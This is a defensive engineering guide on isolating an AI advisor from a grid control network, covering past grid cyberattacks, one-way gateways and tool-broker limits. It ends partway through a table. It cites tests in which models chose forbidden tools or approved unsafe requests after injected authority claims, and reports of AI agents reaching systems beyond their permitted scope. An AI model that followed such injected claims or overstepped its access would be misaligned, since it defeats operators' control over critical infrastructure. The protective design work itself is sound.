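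SCADA and EMS products also have programming interfaces, through which other software reads data or starts functions. An interface that an engineer opens for reports may also accept commands. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes a probable example from 2022, which the security company Mandiant investigated. The attackers gained access to the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) hosting the victim's SCADA server. They used the SCADA product's own utility to run a script, and an unscheduled outage followed on 10 October.

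Proska and colleagues never recovered the script, so they inferred its breaker commands from the surrounding files and the outage. They don't give the size of the outage. The SCADA software was an obsolete version that left the programming interface open by default. The manufacturer has disabled it by default in versions released since 2014.

For an advisor, the hypervisor matters more than the script. Suppose the advisor and the SCADA server run as virtual machines on the same computer, and a firewall rule blocks all traffic between them. The port test for the first requirement would pass, but anyone who controls the hypervisor controls both machines. The trace therefore has to include the hypervisor as well as the network.

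### Shared accounts, remote access and the operator's workstation

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies, starting all three attacks within half an hour of each other. According to CISA, several people operated the breakers remotely, using either administration tools the companies already had or control software over a remote-access connection. The companies believe the attackers had acquired valid passwords beforehand.

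CISA's account relies on interviews because its team couldn't examine the technical evidence independently. E-ISAC and SANS reached the same conclusion from public information. Malware helped the attackers get in and delayed the recovery, but people using the control software opened the breakers. E-ISAC and SANS report that at least 27 substations were disconnected and suspect that the true number is higher, which is almost certainly right because their analysis also cites one company's report of 30. Dragos reports that the interruption lasted around six hours and that some control rooms lacked automated control for about a year.

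An advisor adds to this problem if its server shares a login or a remote-access server with the control system. The second requirement covers passwords on the advisor's server, but the remote-access server may hold passwords too. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack on a large heat-and-power plant. The attackers entered through a remote-access device that had saved shortcuts to internal servers, some with the password included.

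That plant supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. Its security software blocked the destructive program that the attackers released on 29 December 2025. The same day, they damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms, which they had entered through internet-facing remote access that didn't require a second login factor. The farms lost communication and remote control but kept generating. CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos suspected a different group.

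The turbine stopped at a smaller plant that supplied heat to 50,000 residents, and this case is the most useful for tracing. The regional grid operator required a serial link between its network and the wind farm's controller, a simple connection that makes it harder to attack one side from the other. The wind farm met this requirement, but no requirement covered the administrative interface of the cellular router on that link, and the router also had an ordinary network connection to the rest of the farm.

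According to CERT Polska's reconstruction, the attackers then logged in to the router and got into the grid operator's private cellular network through it. Any device on that network could contact any other. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and used it to enter the plant's control network. They explored for about a week before stopping the turbine and the water-treatment system. Customers did not lose heat or electricity, and the plant's staff initially blamed a contractor doing maintenance.

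An engineer who traced only the permitted data would have found the serial link and approved it. The trace for an advisor must therefore include the administrative interface of every router, firewall and gateway on the route. It also shouldn't assume that a route ends at a private network. CERT Polska found the same open arrangement common in Poland and recommends treating such networks as untrusted.

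The operator's workstation is another shared machine if the advisor runs in a window on it, because the software that issues commands runs there too. In 2015 the attackers took over workstations and locked the operators out. The danger is greater if the advisor can click and type in other programs, as some AI agents can, because it could then select a breaker and confirm the command as an operator does. Running the advisor on a separate computer with its own screen removes this route.

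E-ISAC and SANS also describe limiting each workstation to part of the grid. If the invented control centre divided its 60 substations equally among four desks, an intruder at one desk could operate only 15 of them.

### Schedules, limits, code and settings

Some outputs are indirect writes, which are changes to data that another system later turns into actions. In the 2015 attack, the intruders used the management interface of the backup power supplies to schedule their shutdown. As a result, at least one of the companies lost power to its own buildings or computers after the blackout began.

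An advisor could make a similar change by mistake. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 180 megawatts, and each has a limit of 300. Opening one would put 360 megawatts on the other, so the contingency analysis warns against it. But the advisor writes suggested limits to a file that the EMS imports every night, and one night the file gives 400 megawatts for each line. The warning disappears, the operator opens a line, and the other one overloads, even though the advisor never sent a command and the EMS worked as designed.

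An error in the network model can hide the same danger, for example by showing a third line in service when it is out. Operators and field crews follow a switching order, which is a numbered list of operations, and can carry out a wrong step several hours after it was written. Generation schedules need particular care because automatic generation control may act on them without another human decision.

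The trace should include code and settings written by the advisor. A script has the permissions of the account that runs it, so if an engineer tests the advisor's script on a machine that can reach the SCADA server, the script can reach it too. A faulty relay settings file is even easier to overlook because it may have no effect until the next short circuit, when the relay trips too late or trips the wrong line.

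The attackers in the Polish incident uploaded corrupted software to substation controllers, and in two cases they deleted files from protective relays, which then shut down. The trace therefore has to cover routes to the controllers and relays themselves, as well as to the breakers.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached systems outside their permitted scope. An engineer should therefore trace everything that code generated by the advisor could reach, including anything its instructions forbid.

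### People who act on the advice

An operator who opens a breaker on the advisor's recommendation completes a route that no gateway can interrupt, and the utility bought the advisor so that operators would use it. The intruders in the four attacks did not open breakers by persuading an operator to do it, so these cases provide no evidence about how often false advice would succeed. Evidence about operators' reliance on advice has to come from other sources.

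The trace should still name each person who reads the advisor's output, what that person can do with it, and which independent check comes before that action. Besides the control-room operator, these readers include the planner who prepares tomorrow's outages, the protection engineer who chooses relay settings, and the field crew that receives a switching order.

If a planner pastes the advisor's suggestion into an ordinary switching order, the operator on the next shift sees a document from a trusted colleague, with no indication that software proposed one of the steps. The utility can reduce this risk by requiring the label and the sources to stay with any copied text.

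### The routes in the invented control centre

The planned advisor has its own server outside the control network and receives measurements through a one-way gateway. Operators read its advice on a separate screen, and planners receive a nightly report. The table lists each route found in the two traces, the main barrier on it, and the closest parallel in the four attacks.

| Route | How it could lead to a breaker | Main barrier | Type of barrier | Closest parallel |
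|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct protocol message | The advisor's server sends a command to a substation controller | One-way gateway, and no link to the substation network | Network design | Ukraine 2016 |
| SCADA or EMS programming interface | The interface accepts a command along with data requests | One-way gateway, with queries only to a copy of the data | Network design | Ukraine 2022 (probable) |
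| Shared physical computer | An intruder controls the hypervisor under both the advisor and the SCADA server | Separate hardware | Network design | Ukraine 2022 |
| Shared backup server | The backup server can log in to both systems | A second backup server for the advisor | Network design | None |
| Supplier's remote access | One remote-access server leads to both systems | A separate server with no link to the control network | Network design | Ukraine 2015, Poland 2025 |
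| Operator workstation | The advisor's window runs beside the operator display | A separate computer and screen | Network design | Ukraine 2015 |
| Reused password or key | A login from the advisor's server also works on the control system | Separate accounts | Software limits | Ukraine 2015 and 2016 |
| Generated code | A script from the advisor runs on a machine with control access | Scripts run only in an isolated area of the advisor's server | Software limits | Ukraine 2022 (a human-directed script) |
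| Outage schedule | Planning software imports the nightly report as approved outages | The import accepts comments but no changes | Software limits | Ukraine 2015 (backup power) |
| Line limits and network model | The EMS imports values that the advisor wrote | The import rejects files from the advisor | Software limits | None |
| Switching order | A planner copies a wrong step into the order | A second planner checks every step | People | None |
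| Relay or controller settings | An engineer loads the suggested settings | A second engineer reviews and tests them | People | None |
| Live switching advice | The operator opens the breaker that the advisor recommends | The operator checks the advice against other sources | People | None |

Network design closes six of the thirteen routes, software limits close four, and people guard three. The six are the easiest to trust because an inspector can examine the cables, hardware and recorded traffic without relying on the advisor's software. They still depend on tracing every route. The shared backup server, for example, connects to both sides of the one-way gateway and so bypasses it, which an engineer who inspected only the gateway would miss.

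An update or a changed setting can remove the four software limits, so the utility has to retest them after every change. Anyone who can make false advice look right can still use the three routes guarded by people.

Routes can change even if the advisor stays the same. For example, a planner who is tired of retyping might write a small program that loads the nightly report straight into the outage schedule. The program would bypass the import limit in the table without altering any file on the advisor's server. The utility should therefore repeat the trace whenever a new program or person starts to read the advisor's output.

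## Sending data out of the control network in one direction

An advisor needs measurements that are only a few seconds old. It would usually request them from a server in the control network, but an intruder who takes over the advisor could use the same connection to send malicious traffic. In the invented control centre, the control network instead sends data out continuously, without waiting for a request, over a link that can carry nothing back.

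Pushing data out of the control network is the preferred method in the nine agencies' guidance on AI, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) treats it as the normal pattern in OT. Zero trust security assumes an intruder is already inside, so it checks every access instead of trusting a machine because of where it is in the network. A one-way link suits this approach because it protects the control network even after an intruder has taken over everything on the advisor's side.

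*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, gives the most specific design. The utility copies data one way from its historian to a second one in a buffer network. Office systems query the copy and never contact the original. The invented centre uses the same design for its advisor.

### From the SCADA server to the operator's second screen

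The data pass through seven pieces of equipment:

1. The source server, inside the control network, collects the latest values from the SCADA server and the EMS.
2. The sending proxy, also inside the control network, reads the source server through an ordinary connection. It picks out the values on an approved export list and puts them into numbered packets.
3. The one-way gateway carries the packets out. In a common design, the control side has a light transmitter, the other side has a light receiver, and one optical fibre joins them. The receiving side has nothing that could transmit, so no program there can send a signal back, whatever its permissions.
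4. The receiving proxy checks that the packets are complete and correctly formed, and unpacks the values.
5. The replica database stores the values and answers queries in place of the original.
6. The advisor queries the replica. A badly written query can slow down the replica, but the SCADA server carries on as before.
7. A separate computer and screen at the operator's desk show the advice.

The utility has to choose the gateway's position carefully. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives the example of a gateway between Purdue levels 2 and 3, which may protect the lower levels from an incident higher up. This position wouldn't work in many grid control centres, where the EMS is at level 3 and has to send generation set points down through SCADA. The invented centre keeps SCADA and the EMS together on the protected side and puts the gateway at their outer edge.

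A falsified measurement crosses the gateway as easily as a true one, so the advisor needs separate checks on what it receives.

### Why the link needs a proxy at each end

Most programs exchange data over TCP, a protocol that uses replies to guarantee delivery. Before any data move, the sender must request a connection, the receiver must answer, and the sender must confirm the answer. Through a one-way gateway, the answer cannot reach the sender, which repeats its request a few times and gives up. Even after a connection opens, the sender needs acknowledgements for the data it has sent and stalls without them.

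The proxies give each database the replies it needs, so no reply has to cross the gateway. The sending proxy has a normal two-way connection with the source server, entirely inside the control network. It then sends the values through the gateway using UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't require replies. The receiving proxy has its own two-way connection with the replica.

NIST's glossary entry *unidirectional gateway* defines the term as a combination of hardware that is physically unable to send anything back and software that replicates databases and imitates the servers that programs expect to find. Vendors disagree about the name. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* presents the gateway as the modern form of the data diode and says that diodes are very difficult to integrate into conventional networks. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells diodes, claims that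 the term "unidirectional gateway" arose for products that fail to meet the certification standard for true diodes. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways Guide* (2025) also cautions that some products sold as unidirectional gateways consist entirely of software. Whatever the product is called, a buyer should ask the supplier to identify the part that makes a return signal impossible.

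### How much data, and how old

Suppose each reading takes 16 bytes: 4 for the number of the measured point, 4 for the value, 6 for the time and 2 for quality flags, which show whether the meter or its link had a fault. The load for the invented centre's 20,000 points is:

- 20,000 points × 16 bytes = 320,000 bytes per scan
- 320,000 bytes ÷ 4 seconds = 80,000 bytes per second
- 80,000 bytes × 8 bits = 640,000 bits per second, or 0.64 Mbit/s

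If the sending proxy puts 80 readings in each packet, a scan needs 250 packets. Headers, checksums and the gaps between packets together add about 86 bytes to each packet, which brings the load to 0.68 Mbit/s. Sending every packet twice, in case one is lost, doubles this to 1.37 Mbit/s. If the EMS also exports a 5-megabyte state estimate every minute, the total is about 2 Mbit/s.

That is 2% of an ordinary 100 Mbit/s link, so this centre has no reason to pay extra for a fast gateway. Storage needs more planning, because the raw readings alone fill 6.9 gigabytes a day, or about 2.5 terabytes a year.

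Data age is a tighter constraint than data volume. Under the fourth requirement, the advisor withholds switching advice if a SCADA value is more than 12 seconds old. This estimate allows half a second to read the source server, one second for the duplicate packet to arrive if the original is lost, one second to update the replica and one second for the advisor's query. A reading is then up to 3.5 seconds old when the advisor gets it, and up to 7.5 seconds old just before the next scan replaces it. One missed scan raises that maximum to 11.5 seconds, which is just within the limit, but two in a row raise it to 15.5 seconds, so the advisor withholds switching advice until a new reading arrives.

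### What an intruder on the advisor's server could still do

A utility has cheaper ways to supply the data than a hardware gateway. We can compare the options fairly by assuming that an intruder has administrator rights on the advisor's server, knows every password stored there and has plenty of time. With any of the connections, this intruder can read what the advisor has received and put false advice on the screen, but what the intruder can do to the control network depends on the connection.

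A hardware gateway prevents the intruder from doing anything through the link, so the intruder would need another route, such as the shared backup server in the earlier trace or physical access to the building.

A firewall that allows only outbound connections still lets data into the control network, because "outbound" describes only which side opens the connection. Once a server in the control network has connected to the advisor, replies come back through the same connection. As NCSC explains, a firewall that tracks connections can let this return traffic in without a separate rule. An intruder can send a malformed reply that exploits a flaw in the program that opened the connection, attack the firewall itself, or wait for somebody to add a careless rule.

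Outbound connections are still safer than inbound ones, and NCSC recommends that every connection with an OT network start inside it. The control network then needs no ports open to connections from outside. NIST finds that organisations vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic, and advises them to consider making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones.

A control network can also send data out as UDP packets through a firewall that blocks all traffic in the other direction. NCSC accepts this as the simplest form of one-way traffic but suggests considering hardware for high-threat or high-risk environments. It says that with hardware, a configuration mistake can't turn two-way communication back on. NCSC's suggestion applies to a control centre that can open breakers in 60 substations, which is clearly a high-risk environment.

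A read-only account on a live server gives an intruder a working login inside the control network. If its permissions work as intended, the intruder can't change any values but can still slow the server with heavy queries or try to exploit a flaw in its database software. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 worked from similar database servers. A firewall that inspects the content of messages could block write commands and pass the rest, but it would have to decrypt any encrypted traffic first, and NCSC warns that this places great trust in the inspecting device. A read-only account also breaks the first requirement, because the advisor's server has to open a connection to the control system.

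A replica in an intermediate network protects the control network better when the data reach it through a hardware gateway than through a firewall. With a firewall, an intruder has to take over the replica first but can then use it to send malicious replies to the control network. A hardware gateway blocks that route even if the intruder takes over the replica. The gateway and the replica therefore work best together, and NCSC's design combines them.

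The delays in the table are estimates for the invented centre, and the costs are relative because prices vary by site. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of independent teaching notes, also rates diodes as more expensive than firewalls and more complex at first.

| Connection | What the intruder can do to the control network | Cost | Added delay | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gateway with proxies and a replica | Nothing through this link | Highest: a gateway, two proxies and a database server | Up to 3.5 seconds | Update the proxies on each side separately, and watch for missing data |
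| Firewall with outbound connections only | Send malicious replies, or attack the firewall | Moderate, and low if the centre already has a suitable firewall | Under 1 second | Patch the firewall promptly and review its rules |
| Read-only account on a live server | Log in, overload the server or exploit its software | Lowest | Under 1 second | Patch a live server, change passwords and review permissions |
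| Replica in an intermediate network, behind firewalls | Take over the replica, then send malicious replies | Moderate: firewalls and a database server | 1 to 3 seconds | Patch the replica and firewalls, and compare the replica with the original |

The gateway's maintenance advantage is larger than it may appear from the maintenance column. Because control-room servers run continuously, engineers can often patch them only during planned maintenance. A late patch on a live server or a firewall can leave a way into the control network. A late patch on the receiving proxy is also a weakness, but the link still carries data in only one direction.

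An extra delay of two or three seconds matters little to an operator who takes several minutes to decide. The utility can also save money by installing only one gateway. If the gateway fails, the centre loses its advisor, but operators must be able to work without it anyway.

### Questions, updates and clocks

The operator types questions on the advisor's own computer and the advisor answers from the replica, so questions never have to enter the control network. The network twin also runs outside the control network, using an exported copy of the grid model. The control side should send a new copy, with a version number, whenever engineers change the model in the EMS. Otherwise the twin may test a switching action on an outdated model.

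Some questions need data outside the export, such as a relay's detailed record of a short circuit. An engineer on the control side can approve the record and send it through the gateway. This is slower than an automatic request, so some utilities will want to install a second gateway that carries requests inwards.

Owl Cyber Defense recommends a pair of diodes for two-way traffic, with unalterable controls on the types of data each can carry, and claims that this is just as secure. NCSC calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern", a common design that engineers should avoid, when software on the trusted side has to process the incoming content. NCSC has the better argument, because an inward diode would deliver an intruder's malicious file to that software as reliably as it delivers an operator's question. The "Cross Domain" systems that NCSC accepts for two-way traffic must at least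 check the structure of untrusted content in hardware before software reads it. An advisor doesn't need two-way traffic, because the operator can type questions on the other side of the gateway.

Updates to the AI model don't cross the gateway either. For security software in OT networks, CISA recommends that a staging server in the buffer network download updates and pass them on, so that the protected machines have no two-way contact with the supplier. The same arrangement suits an advisor, with the staging server downloading the new model and an engineer comparing its digital fingerprint with the supplier's. The utility then tests and approves the model before installation.

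The sending proxy is harder to update because it sits inside the control network. Someone may have to carry the update in on a memory stick, and CISA considers removable media a significant way for attackers to get into isolated networks. CISA recommends encrypting the data, checking signatures before opening the files, restricting who may use such devices and auditing their use.

The one-way gateway also complicates setting the advisor's clock. A computer usually sets its clock by requesting the time from a server, but the advisor can't send requests into the control network. A time server that both networks could reach might become a route around the gateway, so the invented centre gives the advisor's network its own satellite clock.

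An error in that clock could let old data past the limit. If the advisor's clock is 10 seconds slow, a reading that is 20 seconds old appears to be 10 seconds old and passes the 12-second limit. The receiving proxy can detect this by comparing its own clock with the time stamps on arriving data. The difference should stay close to the normal transit time. If a time stamp is later than the proxy's current time, at least one clock is wrong.

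### Data that the sender cannot resend

With TCP, the sender can detect a missing packet and resend it, but a sender behind a one-way gateway cannot detect the loss. The hypothetical control centre sends 250 packets per scan, or 5.4 million a day before duplicates. If one in a million is lost, the replica misses about five packets a day, each containing 80 readings.

Losing a packet hardly matters for ordinary measurements, since the next scan brings fresh values 4 seconds later. Sending each packet twice would reduce the losses to one in about 500 years if each loss were independent, but packets are often lost together. If the receiving proxy takes ten minutes to restart, the replica misses 150 full scans, and duplicates sent a second later don't help.

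Lost messages are more dangerous if the source sends only changes. If a breaker opens and the one message reporting it is lost, the replica will show the breaker as closed until the breaker next moves, which could be months later. Until then, every power-flow study on the advisor's side will start from the wrong grid layout. Sending all 20,000 values every 4 seconds corrects the error within one scan.

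An alarm is different because it may occur only once. The sending proxy can number the alarms and repeat the last hour's list every minute so the receiving proxy can fill any gaps. For longer interruptions, the sending proxy can keep several days of data, which someone on the control side can resend.

When no new alarms arrive, the grid may be quiet or the link may have failed. The sending proxy should therefore transmit a short signal at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. The advisor's screen should always show the age of the newest data.

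### Where to put the screen

The advisor's screen should be at the operator's desk, because operators are unlikely to walk across the room for advice during an emergency. But this puts equipment from both networks within the same operator's reach, so the advisor needs its own computer, keyboard and mouse.

Some common tools for using two computers together would undo the separation. A switch that lets one keyboard control both computers also connects to both. Software that moves a mouse pointer or copied text between computers normally uses a network connection, which would bypass the gateway. Locked sockets and cables of different colours make accidental connections less likely.

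### Local or cloud hosting

The gateway protects the control network equally well whether the advisor runs in the next room or in a supplier's data centre. But the advisor's location affects who can read the utility's data, who could tamper with the advice, and whether the advisor is available in an emergency.

Confidentiality is another reason to favour local hosting for live switching advice, besides the difficulty of running a BES Cyber System in the cloud under the CIP standards. In their guidance on AI, CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside parties host. They distinguish engineering data, such as network diagrams, which remain valuable to attackers for years, from measurements that soon go out of date. An advisor with a network twin needs a full model of the grid, so hosting it in the cloud would give the provider the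 more valuable engineering data. If a supplier trains a model on the measurements, the model may also retain traces of them long after they go out of date.

A contract can reduce some of these risks. CISA and its partners recommend clauses on data protection, access, incident response and audits, and they point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government. A contract gives the utility a remedy after a leak, but it can't make the grid model secret again.

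During an attack, a utility may need to cut its outside connections, and it would then lose access to the cloud advisor. NCSC suggests that a site may safely keep hardware-enforced one-way links running while it isolates everything else. A local advisor could then continue to receive live data, as long as it doesn't depend on the office network for logins or other services.

| | Local hosting | Cloud hosting |
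|---|---|---|
| Grid model and measurements | Stay on the utility's premises | Pass to the supplier and perhaps its subcontractors |
| Who could tamper with the advice | Intruders or staff with access to the local server | The same kinds of people at the supplier, plus anyone who steals a cloud login |
| During isolation from outside networks | Can keep working | Stops |
| Delay | Local network only | Adds an internet connection whose delay varies |
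| Cost | Buying the computers and replacing them later | Regular fees, with a smaller initial purchase |
| Maintenance | The utility patches the server and tests each model | The supplier does much of the work, but may change the model on its own schedule |

A local server may limit the utility to a smaller model than a cloud supplier could offer. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) presents eGridGPT as software designed to run on the utility's premises, even on a laptop, with a commercial historian as its data source. The slides describe design aims and contain no measurements of speed or accuracy. Choi also advises utilities to develop their own models "to avoid NERC CIPs concern". This overstates the benefit, because the 15-minute test in CIP-002 applies regardless of who built the model.

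Cloud hosting is more reasonable for an assistant that searches public standards or training manuals. Such an assistant needs no live data or grid model, and operators lose little if it becomes unavailable.

### How a one-way design fails

In most failures, the gateway still works, but a new route bypasses it. CISA warns that people can bridge an air gap (a complete physical separation) or misconfigure a VLAN (a software division of one physical network into several).

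| Failure | How it usually begins | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Second network card | An installer connects the advisor's server to the control network to copy a file | The server has two active network addresses, or a cable leads to an unlisted socket |
| Temporary support link | A supplier opens remote access to repair the sending proxy, and nobody closes it | Remote sessions outside the approved hours, or an unlisted modem |
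| Open firewall route beside the gateway | The old data feed stays on while engineers test the new one | The advisor's data keep updating after someone unplugs the gateway |
| Shared maintenance network | Administrators want to manage both proxies from one computer | One computer can log in to both proxies |
| Misconfigured VLAN | Both networks share a switch, and someone assigns a socket to the wrong one | A device from one network appears in the other's address list |
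| Software-only "gateway" | The buyer relies on the product's name | A setting can reverse the direction, or the sending side reports that its data arrived |
| Frozen feed | The sending proxy loses the source server and repeats the last values | Packets keep arriving, but the readings and their time stamps never change |

The sending side of a true one-way link cannot detect whether data arrived. If its software confirms delivery, some signal is coming back.

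Temporary support links need to shut off automatically at a set time. NCSC recommends routing outside support through an intermediary in the buffer network and switching each connection on only when somebody needs it. The safest way to support the sending proxy is to have the supplier's technician visit the site.

CISA notes that excessive traffic into an OT network, particularly commands from outside, may be a sign of poor separation. A one-way gateway makes this much easier to monitor because no packets should arrive from the advisor's network. A monitor on the control network can raise an alarm at the first one, without needing a baseline of normal traffic. It has to cover every entrance to the control network, since the packet will probably come through a connection missing from the network diagrams.

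## Restricting the advisor's tools, accounts and outputs

The one-way gateway keeps the advisor's traffic out of the control network, but it doesn't limit what the advisor does on its own side, where it can query the replica database, run studies on the network twin and write reports that people and programs read. Blocking four of the thirteen routes in the earlier trace depends on software limits, which must be kept where the language model can't change them.

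### How a language model calls a tool

A language model only produces text. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, explain that it predicts each piece of text from what came before, and that nothing in this process enforces the laws of physics. To run a power-flow study, the model needs a second program, often called a tool broker. They work in a loop:

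1. The broker gives the model the operator's question and a list of functions. Each entry has a name, a description and the arguments the function accepts.
2. The model outputs a structured request, for example "run_switching_study" with a breaker number.
3. The broker reads the request and runs the function under an account that the broker holds.
4. The broker adds the result to the model's input.
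5. The model outputs another request or a final answer.

The model's output can affect other systems only in step 3, when the broker acts on it. If the broker runs whatever the model requests, the model effectively has every permission of the broker's account. The broker can instead check each request before running it, and this check works the same way whatever the model outputs.

Rojas and colleagues would have the model interpret the question and explain the answer, a trusted solver do the calculations, and a verification gate check the result before the operator sees it. If the result still fails the check after a limited number of retries, the system reports a failure instead of giving the operator an invented number.

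### Why an instruction is not an access control

An instruction such as "never operate equipment" is part of the model's input text, along with the alarms, the documents and the operator's question. It makes the advisor less likely to request a function that opens breakers, but if that function is on the broker's list, the broker will still run it when the advisor requests it.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks for which a forbidden tool was the best fit. In one task, an agent with access only to analytics tools received a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and wanted a $5,000 refund. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool.

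| Model | No guidance | Instructions list the allowed tools and forbid all others | Broker removes the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates won't carry over to a control room, because Uppala tested small models that are no longer current and forced them to select a tool every time. In a separate test that let them decline, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of the requests that its allowed tools couldn't satisfy. The zeros in the last column are guaranteed because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list, which is the reason to prefer removal. Even with a 4% failure rate, an attacker who can try 50 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

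Newer models do better but still approve some unsafe requests. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on simulated requests to let solar plants export more power. The models could compare the estimated voltages with independent customer meters, and they usually did so without being told to. Xia then added a note to the requests saying that verification wasn't required. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku approved two in full without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. A gate outside the models blocked all three approvals.

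Instructions can also fail without an attack. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) notes that an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to take unwanted actions. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests the broker has to block. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports that the instructions and software around a deployed model can cut its measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A utility should treat this as a reduction in attempts and put the access control in the broker.

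### The limits to set in the broker

The invented control centre gives its advisor seven functions. The numerical limits are examples.

| Function | What it does | Limit on each call |
|---|---|---|
| read_points | Returns the latest measurements from the replica | 500 named points |
| point_history | Returns past measurements from the replica | 24 hours |
| list_alarms | Returns recent alarms | 1,000 alarms |
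| get_estimate | Returns the latest state estimate | One substation and its neighbours |
| run_switching_study | Predicts power flows after breaker changes | 3 breakers, on a temporary copy of the grid model |
| run_contingencies | Tests the loss of single lines and generators | A fixed list of cases |
| search_procedures | Finds passages in approved documents | Documents that the operator may read |

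The list has no function for running a database command, opening a web page, sending a message or writing a file, because each of those could do many different things depending on the text the model puts into it. If operators need a calculation that the seven functions don't cover, the advisor's script runs in the isolated area described in the trace, without network access or passwords.

An engineer has to check what each function changes, including temporary files and logs, because a function whose name suggests that it only reads or simulates might also write data. A study function might save its result in a file that another program imports, and a search function might record the question in a database that planners read. An advisor can also use a permitted service in ways nobody intended. According to *Subjects, Not Authors*, the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used a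 permitted software mirror to communicate with one another.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that fine-grained access control suits tools with clearly defined meanings and is much harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A broker can assess a request to study the opening of breaker 1207, but not a request to click at a certain screen position, because the same click could open a menu or a breaker.

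The broker needs its own accounts, none of which can issue a command. The invented centre uses one account for the replica, another for the network twin and a third for documents, so a flaw in the document search doesn't expose the grid model. Each request also carries a signed token that identifies the advisor and the operator who asked. Uppala's broker uses the agent's role, stated in such a token, to decide which functions to show the model. It checks the permission again when a request arrives, because a model can output the name of a function it was never shown. The filtering took about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine. It would not protect against a stolen signing key, a wrongly labelled function or an agent that passes its task to another agent with wider permissions.

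A limit of eight function calls per question stops the loop from running on. With a 5-second time-out on each call and about 2 seconds for each of the model's nine outputs, an answer takes at most about 58 seconds. Measurements from the first call could therefore be about a minute old when the advice is ready, which exceeds the 12-second limit on the age of SCADA values. The broker must read the relevant measurements again and repeat the switching study just before it displays the advice. A fresh reading is normally up to 7.5 seconds old, which leaves 4.5 seconds for the study. If the network twin takes longer than that, the utility needs a faster twin or a different limit.

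The advice should be a typed output, a record with fixed fields: the breaker's number, the word "open" or "close", the study that tested the action, the measurements used, and an explanation in ordinary text. The broker can then reject advice that names an unknown breaker or an action no study tested. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes such structured outputs as a shift from "fragile text prompts to enforceable interfaces", but adds that systems still need lists of allowed tools, isolation and logs.

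Switching software could read typed advice as easily as an operator can. To keep the advice from passing to that software automatically, the broker doesn't save it in a format the software can import, and the only program that can request it is the advisor's own display.

### A transmission design with rules outside the model

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (September 2026), Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos present a design close to this arrangement. They connected a language model to a network twin of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses (the points where lines meet) and 46 lines, and put a "governance layer" between the two to do the broker's job.

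The model may output only a tool request or a final answer. The layer treats both as data and never executes them as code. It checks that the tool is one of nine on its list, that the arguments are valid, and that the model hasn't already made the same request. Each question is limited to five steps, and the layer records every request, including those it blocks.

Three of the tools need the operator's approval. When the model requests one of them, the layer pauses and shows the operator a prompt with a single-use approval token. The token works only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments, and by default it expires after 300 seconds. An approval to study the loss of one line therefore can't be used for a different line.

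The layer also controls the numbers in an answer. Each result from the twin gets an identifier, such as F1, along with its unit, time and source. The model writes the identifier, and the layer fills in the value. If the model writes a number directly, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results.

Mylonas and colleagues tested four rules: only listed tools run, no run exceeds the step limit, no tool that needs approval runs without it, and every number comes from the twin or its data. Their 118 tasks included routine questions, malformed requests, missing data, failed services and 14 adversarial cases. All four rules held in 590 runs with the main model, a 12-billion-parameter model that a utility could host itself, and in 1,416 runs across four models. During the 590 runs, the main model requested an unlisted tool 15 times, and the layer blocked every request.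 The model chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs where tool choice was measured and completed 93.7% of all tasks. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to answers that typically took about 2 seconds.

The team also tested the system without its protections. With the whole layer removed, the model ran a tool without approval in all 45 runs that required it. This was almost inevitable, since nothing made the model wait. Only 39.2% of its answers contained fully supported numbers. Removing one protection at a time was more informative. When the layer stopped checking arguments, half of the malformed requests ran, and without the step limit, one run made 14 calls. In another version, the team kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple rule-based program. The program obeyed all four rules, because the layer enforces them with or without a language model. But it was less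 flexible and found the right tool in only 77.4% of runs.

An answer can comply with every rule and still be wrong. In 11 runs the model used the wrong source, date, hour or number of records. In one, it answered a question about forecast load with the generation forecast. The number was genuine and correctly labeled, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake, but no operators took part, and the test program gave the approvals itself. In three runs the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the task asked for two, a kind of mistake that an approval rule can't detect.

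The simulated attackers could influence the operator's questions, the measurements and the availability of services, but the tests assumed that the layer itself was secure. An intruder who could change its code could remove all four rules. None of the three "side-effect tools" that need approval can operate equipment. One simulates the loss of a line and the other two start forecasts. The results are good evidence that a utility can confine a model to a list of tools, but the tests didn't cover whether a model could switch breakers safely.

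### When a program releases the command

Other researchers let the model's proposals reach equipment through an authorization gate, a deterministic program outside the model that releases or blocks each proposed action. With this design, the agent still has a command path to the equipment.

| | Advisor | Agent behind an authorization gate |
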